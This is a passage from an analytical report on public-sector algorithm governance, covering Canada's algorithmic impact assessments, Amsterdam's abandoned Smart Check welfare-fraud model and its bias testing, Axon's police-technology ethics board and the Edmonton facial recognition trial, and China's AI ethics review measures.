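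The Government of Canada lists changes that require a new assessment, such as upgrading the system's analytical abilities, applying it to a different group of people or using it for another service. Security patches and routine maintenance don't require one, and neither does retraining a model unless it significantly affects the model's abilities or how it works.

That last exception matters for AI because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways its owner doesn't notice. Someone has to test the new version to know whether the change is significant. The department makes that judgment about its own system, much as the Army Corps of Engineers made the first judgment about new evidence on the Elk Creek Dam. If the model belongs to an outside supplier, the department may not know exactly what changed.

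### The 2025 amendments

The Secretariat reviews the Directive about every two years. The fourth review led to amendments in June 2025, which the Government of Canada says made systems more transparent, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring. The questionnaire grew from 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions to the current 65 and 41, with more detail about systems, algorithms and impacts. Departments with existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada.

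The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation document, explains the reasoning behind many of the changes. One goal was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each AIA before publication, and that departments, before launching a system, send the Secretariat a signed summary of how their use of it meets the Directive's requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these reports. It also proposed extending notice and formal approval to Level I, which previously needed neither.

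Another proposal would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides after a system launches, then use these records to find and fix problems. This would give follow-up reviews much better evidence than asking officials to fill in the same form again. If officers overrode the benefits system in a third of cases involving one illness, for example, the department would have a specific fault to investigate.

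From 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let a department satisfy the peer review rule by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. In a draft revision, the Secretariat proposed closing this loophole because a journal was unlikely to examine all the technical and ethical questions that the Directive covers. But the draft also dropped the duty to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that departments no longer had to release any other source code.

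The consultation also raised the possibility of banning some uses, including emotion recognition and scoring people on their social behaviour. A draft of these rules asked officials to consider the cumulative effects of AI on communities and "risks to the democracy of Canada". This addresses the problem of concentrated advantage much more closely than anything in the questionnaire, but it would have appeared in a separate directive and carried no points.

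### Whether departments comply

The Directive had a slow start. Research Money, citing The Globe and Mail, reported that departments had submitted only one AIA, which came from the Treasury Board itself. This was partly because the Directive required AIAs only for new systems, and the Board said more would follow as departments completed more projects.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, reports that the department had published seven AIAs by December 2023. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) found that the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had also used the process. The Secretariat's staff called the AIA a work in progress and had revised its questions and scoring several times.

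These figures show that departments use the tool, but calculating a compliance rate also requires knowing how many systems should have an AIA. The government published an early version of a register of its AI systems in late 2025. Officials compiled it from AIAs and other sources, including freedom of information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

Dividing the number of published AIAs by the number of systems in the register would be misleading. The register includes AI that has nothing to do with administrative decisions, such as tools for internal research, and the Directive covers automated systems that don't use AI. For a fair test, a reviewer would have to check whether the Directive applies to each system in the register and, if so, look for an AIA dated before the launch. The reviewer would also have to search for systems missing from the register, including those that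 don't use AI.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of AIA publication among the challenges. The text in force from 2023 required departments to publish the results before launch, but the guide for peer reviewers didn't appear until January 2025. The fourth review proposed the signed compliance reports because the Secretariat was still looking for a way to verify compliance more than five years after the Directive took effect.

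Publishing an AIA also doesn't prove that its answers are right. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the government's AI register, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and on how they carry out the assessments. A department wants to avoid a scandal, but it also wants to clear its backlog, and a lower score means fewer duties.

The Directive's legal status makes enforcement harder. In the law journal Lex Electronica, Mabkhout uses the Directive as an example of instruments that guide officials' decisions but are not truly legally binding. The 2023 text let the Treasury Board impose any consequence allowed under the law on government finances, so in practice one part of the government decides whether to discipline another.

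### The case for a cheap and public tool

Despite these faults, the questionnaire has advantages that Stanford's more careful review lacks. Any department can complete it without recruiting a panel, and other governments can reuse it under an open licence. Every department answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare how two agencies describe similar systems.

*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early paper on the design, explains that the tool's creators made the scoring visible so that people could see exactly where a project gained risk and how they could reduce it. Designers would learn less from a secret formula and the public could not challenge its weights, though it might be harder to game. The calculations above about consultation and the maximum impact score are possible only because the Secretariat publishes the formula.

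Publication also lets journalists, lawyers and people refused a benefit check a department's specific answers. If a department says its training data represent its applicants and a later audit finds otherwise, the false answer is on record. This helps only if people know the system exists and somebody checks the answers.

The AIA seems most useful for sorting a large number of systems and making officials think about them early. Its score is much less useful as evidence that a particular system is safe. Departments must already be ready to support their answers with evidence on request, so the Secretariat could make the AIA more reliable with little extra work. It could check a random sample of AIAs each year, including those at Level I, and give every unknown answer the highest score until the department finds out.

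## Amsterdam's reviewed and abandoned welfare algorithm

The Smart Check algorithm (Slimme Check in Dutch) picked out welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam. Between 2019 and 2023 the city reviewed it on paper and then measured its effects, first on applications where nothing was at stake and later on live ones, whereas Canadian officials mostly answer questions about what a system might do. The city abandoned the algorithm in November 2023 because officials couldn't be certain that it did not discriminate.

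Outsiders know an unusual amount about the project. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports followed it together, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account. The city gave them documents and several versions of the model, but privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method and results.

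### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. From 2013 to 2019, the national tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). The authority wrongly accused families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee put the number of families at about 26,000, according to *AI Debris* (2026). The Pulitzer Center article reports nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

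In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites a UN expert's view that this was among the first times any court had stopped such a system on human rights grounds. Amsterdam had used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

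### What Smart Check did

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and, in some cases, visit their home unannounced. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, but more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

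The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, have a larger share of them end in rejection, and reduce bias below that of its caseworkers. It projected in one internal document that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier welfare applications and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

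The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had decided which of those cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn their prejudices. The training cases were also unrepresentative of ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged 7% of people.

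Under the procedure in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether an application the model flagged deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

### The reviewers and their verdicts

Amsterdam assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights before the European Union's AI Act required assessments of effects on rights. It also completed an AI impact assessment. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In the register, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic. It also said the model was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate, so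 fewer people would face needless checks.

The Participation Council disagreed. This was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections:

- Inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory.
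- The city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. The Council's letter said that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers dropped age and other inputs that could introduce bias, took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, and then continued the project. A developer can answer the first objection by editing the model, but the other two were about whether the city should build it at all. Only the third was about power, specifically who controls how a government uses data on people who depend on it for money.

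*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found a more extreme case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. Officials filtered out challenges to the system's premise before participation began. In Amsterdam, the challenge reached officials in writing, but they were not obliged to accept it.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who had been advising the city informally on its AI systems, also opposed the project. He warned in a letter that correcting bias against migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off than other applicants. He argued that no list of groups to test would ever be complete. His deeper objection was that the government should not use past data to judge what its citizens will do.

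Elected councillors had little chance to comment on the project. They learned of it in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test for bias, the city first had to choose a measure. It chose the "false positive share", the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the number in that group who applied. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden.

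The invented example below shows what this measure captures and misses. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, but twice as many applications in group B need investigation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need investigation | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 4% | 4% |
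| Wrong flags as a share of sound applications (false positive rate) | 4.4% | 5% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 40% | 25% |
| All flags as a share of applicants | 10% | 16% |

The model passes the city's test. But an applicant in group B whose application is sound is slightly more likely to be investigated than a similar applicant in group A. Flags in group A are also much more likely to be mistaken. Flags would be equally reliable in both groups if the model wrongly flagged 80 people in group B instead of 40, but that would help nobody. They would also be equally reliable if it caught only 60 of group B's 200 faulty applications, but then it would be much more lenient towards group B's errors.

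These conflicts extend beyond the example. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that if two groups differ in how often the thing being predicted occurs, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both must wrongly flag a larger share of one group's innocent people or miss a larger share of one group's real cases.

Smart Check's first version had the same conflict. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications were sound, it flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%).

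The city set aside that measure because it thought the measure reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. This choice is reasonable, but some philosophers would choose differently. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for instance, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. All these measures also depend on knowing which applications deserved investigation. In Amsterdam the evidence for that was investigators' judgment, so if they were harsher on one group, every figure in the comparison would be wrong.

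### The first test and the repair

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results came in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's letter. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

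The team then tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which agencies rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the first model disadvantaged vulnerable groups more than the caseworkers did.

To repair the model, the developers reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to sound ones, and did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the reweighting worked indirectly, by weakening the link between a high score and whatever characteristics non-Western applicants tended to share.

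Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the team decided it could move to a live pilot.

The repair made some other biases worse. The developers had corrected only for nationality, so men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in how often flags were wrong (the false discovery rate) grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis did not include parenthood.

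### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Applicants with children fared worse than others too. The model was meant to send fewer people for investigation, but it sent more than before, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

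Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations occurred because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. The model was trained on cases in which problems were common, so it overestimated how common they were among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have easily fixed that. Nobody has found as simple an explanation for the reversal of the bias.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they published their data and code, while the city's is a short summary without figures. But the journalists relied on city staff to run the tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

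It may still be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive". Whether chance could easily explain a 22% gap depends on how many people the model flagged, and the city's account doesn't include that number. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 36 men and 44 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. With 144 men and 176 women wrongly flagged, the gap would still be 22%, but chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

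In early November de Zwart formally recommended ending the project, advising that Smart Check would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had to prevent unintended discrimination, and the alderman concluded that the city could not be certain it would. Councillors held a technical session on the evaluation and agreed to the decision in April 2024.

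The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether the review succeeded

De Koning defends the process because the city treated Smart Check as an experiment to learn whether the model worked, without assuming that it would. When the model failed to meet the condition, the city stopped within months, even though its own team wanted to continue and years of work would be wasted. The tax authority, by comparison, used its childcare algorithm for six years. Openresearch.amsterdam also credits the Participation Council with a crucial role, because the council's advice changed the model and its concerns resembled those behind the final decision.

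Critics see the same events as a failure. The alderman decided to stop twenty months after the Council advised it, and in that time the city tested the model on real applicants. Anke van der Vliet, a Council member, said the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the Council had opposed the pilot. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

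The stopping condition ended a project that many officials wanted to keep, but it was a poor condition because no test can show with certainty that a system doesn't discriminate. A strict reader could have used it to reject any model, and a lenient one could have accepted almost anything. The Amsterdam court of audit, which checks how the city is run, raised this problem in a report in October 2023. It urged the city's executive to decide on the fairness of algorithms itself, and to discuss with the council how certain it needed to be that they were free of bias. In its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive accepted both recommendations and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval.

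The condition also applied only to the algorithm. When the pilot ended, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a city can apply a single model to every applicant, so a fault can affect all of them at once. That justifies strict testing of the model, but it doesn't excuse ignoring caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. Van der Vliet said the Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

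Participation by affected people worked less well than the stopping condition. De Koning doubts that the Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. That may be true, and a city can't give every advisory group a veto. But whether catching a few faulty applications justifies profiling every applicant is a political question, and the officials building the system were the wrong people to settle it. The elected council could have voted on it in the spring of 2022, before the pilot and at almost no cost.

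In its later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (Openresearch.amsterdam), the city tells staff to be clear from the start about what participants can influence and acknowledges that decisions will sometimes go against them. For Smart Check, that would have meant telling the Council at the first meeting whether the city could accept a recommendation not to build it.

There is also evidence that people who don't receive benefits misjudge what recipients want. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes a survey in which more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain chose between a slow decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Officials who had never claimed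 welfare could easily make the same mistake.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) created a smaller replacement. The executive appoints its members and must explicitly consider their advice but may reject it. Former members of the old council cannot join, so the new body started without anyone who had attended the meetings on Smart Check. The stated reason for excluding them is to give other people a turn, and neither document mentions Smart Check.

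### What only a live test could have shown

The city could have discovered much of what went wrong in the pilot without running one. It knew that problem cases made up more than half of its training data and a much smaller share of ordinary applications, so it could have predicted that the model would flag too many people. It could have found the bias against parents in data it already held. Detecting the reversal of the bias required new applications, but the city could have tested the repaired model on them without consequences for anyone, as it had already done with the first model on recent applications.

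Only a live test can show how staff and the model behave together, because employees may defer to a flag or learn when to ignore it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* reports that in Allegheny County the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children were picked for investigation, but workers' judgment reduced the gap to 9 points. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that evidence of this kind is scarce because few independent researchers have studied deployed public-sector systems inside the organisations that use them.

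Amsterdam's pilot was badly designed for comparing the model with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. (The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but this may refer to the employee who checked the flags.) The city could instead have randomly assigned applications to the model or to a caseworker, and had investigators judge the results without knowing which had raised the flag. It could also have set in advance the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to detect it. These changes would have made De Koning's extra 12 months easier to defend.

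De Zwart thinks the city was solving the wrong problem, and asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

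## Axon's ethics board for police technology

Amsterdam's elected council could have voted on Smart Check, though officials never asked it to. A private company has no such council. Unless a law requires an ethical review, its managers decide whether to hold one and whether to act on it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside ethics board for its AI products in 2018. Axon followed the board's advice against facial recognition in 2019 but overrode the board on armed drones in 2022, and most members resigned. In December 2025, with the board gone, Axon began testing facial recognition on the body cameras of police in Edmonton, Canada.

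### How the board worked

In April 2018, the month the board first met, more than 40 civil rights, technology, media and privacy groups sent it a letter of concern (Fortune, 2018). Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice community to join the board, but most declined. Some were put off by the non-disclosure agreements members had to sign, according to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

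By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people from law enforcement. Axon picked the first members, and after that existing members suggested new ones and the board ratified them. A member who attended both full meetings in a year could receive $15,000, though some declined the money or gave it to charity. The Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas and helped run the meetings. Axon paid it $20,000 towards its costs. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and at one time chaired it.

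The board was purely advisory. Its operating principles were promises from Axon, meant to guarantee the board's independence and give members the information they needed. Axon also promised to involve the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product. At first Axon kept these promises so thoroughly that product presentations left little time for discussion, and staff therefore began sending briefings in advance. Members could send engineers written questions, and in the first year Axon never refused a request for information. Employees could take ethical concerns to a designated board member.

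The board examined each possible use of a technology in four steps. Members described the use, looked for benefits, looked for harms, and then considered design features that might improve the balance. Some ideas failed at the second step because nobody could identify a meaningful benefit. In the third step, members considered misuse, privacy, bias, needless arrests, and how the rest of the industry would respond to Axon's example. Canada's questionnaire has no similar question about a company's influence on its industry.

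The non-disclosure agreements let members talk freely about a technology once Axon had made it public, but not about products in development or products Axon dropped. The board could therefore persuade Axon to abandon a bad idea without the public hearing of it, which makes the board's record hard for outsiders to judge.

### The advice against facial recognition

The board's first public advice concerned face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. Axon was already working on two related techniques, one that detects whether a face is present and one that finds the same face again later in a video. Police could use these to blur faces before releasing footage, and the board strongly supported this use.

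In June 2019 the board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology was less accurate for women than for men, and less accurate for people of colour than for white people. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed.

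Axon gave up little by agreeing at the time, because it had told the board that nobody at the company was working on a face-matching product. Civil liberties groups were also pressing technology companies to stop selling facial recognition to police, so the board was not the only influence. But board members later named other changes they had brought about, including Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

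The board said Axon should not deploy face matching until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. It also wanted evidence of benefits before anyone discussed a particular product, and an open, democratic decision in any place that adopted the technology. If the technology improved enough, the board planned to reconsider whether face matching on body cameras could ever be ethical.

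### The vote on armed drones

Axon first told the board about its idea for a Taser-equipped drone more than a year before the resignations, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members feared that police would misuse the drone, use force more often, and do the most harm in communities that were already overpoliced.

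In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had just begun to write a public report.

On 2 June 2022, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other possible targets, surround those places with live-streaming cameras, and use AI surveillance to activate the drones. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," Friedman told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, adding that the operating principles required Smith to consult the board first.

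Nine members resigned four days later. The board had twelve members according to The Markup and thirteen according to the Policing Project. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), those who resigned wrote that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and that the board had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. They had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had before, but this time it announced the plan without consulting them.

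Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which limit a disaster until help arrives. Axon later estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only shootings by police officers, so it supports the narrow use that four board members were willing to test but provides little evidence about drones in schools.

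### What the resignations achieved

Axon paused the drone program after the resignations. The 8–4 vote had not stopped Smith, partly because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it. The resignations showed customers, investors and journalists that most of Axon's advisers no longer trusted the company. Smith's announcement had also alarmed many other people, so the resignations may not have been decisive, but they surely made the plan harder to defend.

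The departing members were also free to criticise the plan in public. In January 2023 they published a report recommending that Axon meet accuracy and safety thresholds, that local lawmakers approve any drones, and that a human always decide whether to use force. They warned that operators who see people only as figures on a screen may feel less responsible for hurting them.

But once members resign, they can no longer use the threat of leaving as leverage. Those who resigned from Axon's board also lost what they called "an unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making, and Axon was then free to choose their successors.

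In September 2022 Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, a panel of academics and community leaders that advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents led it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon also appeared to have removed the old board's reports and recommendations from its website.

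Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 the company wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones, and the company opposed it. As of September 2023, Axon had no Taser drone for sale and said the work was at an early stage.

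### Facial recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the Edmonton police announced a trial of body cameras with facial recognition, which the old board had opposed. Up to 50 officers would wear the cameras for the rest of the month, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software compared people's faces with police mugshots from two watch lists. One list had 6,341 people police had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or risk of escape, and the other had 724 people wanted for serious crimes, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

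The cameras ran in "silent mode", so officers on patrol did not know when the software found a match. Specially trained officers checked the possible matches later. As in Amsterdam's first test of Smart Check, the police could look for errors without stopping anyone because of them. Silent mode did not protect the privacy of passers-by, whom the cameras could scan without their knowledge or consent.

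Three bodies had some part in reviewing the trial:

- The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, considered the project in September 2025. It did not object, because the trial was only a proof of concept.
- Axon's new ethics council contributed "insights", according to Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. Smith did not say what they were.
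- Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy impact assessment on the day of the announcement, one day before the cameras went live.

McLeod said the police should have waited for the commissioner's review. The police replied that the regulations required them only to submit the assessment. McLeod answered that there is "no exception in the act for pilots", according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She also warned that the trial might end before the review did. It did, and the commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Even if the police are right about the regulations, submitting an assessment the day before a one-month trial gives the regulator almost no chance to change the trial.

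Friedman, by then an outside critic, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Friedman favoured a pilot in principle but wanted local legislators to deliberate first and Axon to publish the evaluations showing that the technology had improved. Friedman made that request through a news agency, but as a board member could have put written questions to Axon's engineers.

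Axon replied that the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Smith wrote that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, that a person would check every match, and that Axon tuned the system to avoid identifying the wrong person even if it sometimes missed someone on the list. But Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Equal performance was one of the old board's conditions, and Axon has not shown that it has met that condition.

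The board distrusted general claims about "accuracy" and wanted to know how often the software makes each kind of mistake, because even a low error rate can produce many false matches when the watch list is long. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. It compares each passer-by with about 7,000 faces, so around 0.7% of people who are not on the list will get a false match, or about 70 in a crowd of 10,000. If ten people in the crowd are on the list and the software finds nine of them, then 70 of its 79 matches (89%) are wrong. Human reviewers may catch many of these errors, but an officer facing a supposedly dangerous person has less time to check than a colleague at the station.

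The trial could have produced real figures to replace these invented ones, but none seem to be public. A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. It is unclear whether they got them. Axon had declined to name its software supplier, but documents obtained by CBC News revealed that it was Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Police in Essex, England, had paused their use of Corsight's software after an early assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

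In April 2026 the police commission was still expecting a report from the force before any further action. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. The commission's chair disputed this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program they had observed in Canada.

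In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced a camera model with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier generations, partly to run AI features that don't exist yet. Axon did not mention facial recognition in the announcement.

The reversal matters well beyond Edmonton because Axon dominates the American market for body cameras. It has told investors that more than 95% of US state and local law enforcement agencies use its technology. When Axon refused to sell face matching in 2019, it kept the technology off a large share of American police cameras. If Axon starts selling face matching, it could spread just as widely.

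### What a better design could have changed

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the main choices, including the board's legal form, who appoints its members, whether its decisions are binding and what it publishes.

Axon chose the first members of its ethics board, but two-thirds of those voting in 2022 opposed a project that the chief executive wanted. The company's power to replace the whole board was a more serious weakness than how members were appointed.

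The board's members signed agreements to keep Axon's secrets, but nobody seems to have been able to enforce Axon's promise to consult them. It would have helped if Axon had written the promise into a contract, or funded the board through a separate body that the company could not close at will. Some governments go further. China, for example, requires ethics committees for some AI work.

A binding vote would have stopped the limited pilot, but it might not have stopped Smith from announcing a different project unless the board's authority also covered announcements. Companies are unlikely to give outsiders a veto over products, and a company that did might show them fewer of its early ideas. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, argues that "law needs to be a backstop".

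Axon could more easily have accepted a rule that it publish the board's advice on a product, with its own reply, at least a month before announcing the product. The public would then have known about the 8–4 vote before Smith spoke, and members would not have had to resign to make their disagreement public. The rule would also have required Axon to explain in 2025 which of the 2019 conditions it thought it had met.

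West Midlands Police in England has a more open ethics committee. Since 2019 it has advised the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner on the force's data projects. In 2020 its members unanimously refused to support further work on a tool for predicting serious violence, after the discovery that a coding error had made the tool look far more accurate than it was. The committee is advisory, as Axon's board was, but it publishes its minutes, so people outside the force can read its advice while its members are still serving.

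## China's compulsory ethics committees for AI

No law required Axon to have an ethics board, so the company could set one up, overrule it and later replace it. China, by contrast, has required ethics committees for some AI work since December 2023. Trial measures issued in spring 2026 give those committees a detailed procedure for AI. A committee can refuse a project, and it must review approved projects again, usually within 12 months.

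Ten government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the measures. The bodies adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, and published them in early April with immediate effect. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation of all 37 articles.

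The measures add to general rules on science ethics from 2023, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The general rules cover AI alongside work on human embryos and laboratory animals, and they still apply to anything the AI measures don't cover. Several important details, such as the majority a committee needs, appear only in the general rules.

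### Committees and service centres

The measures cover AI research, development and related work in mainland China if it could raise ethical problems for people's dignity, lives or health, for public order, or for the environment and sustainable development. An organisation doing such work must set up a committee in line with the 2023 rules, which require one if the organisation's AI research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics but don't define "sensitive". Geopolitechs' commentary describes committees as compulsory for every company and university that develops AI, which seems to overstate the duty. This may make little practical difference, because an organisation without a committee must still commission an outside review of a risky project.

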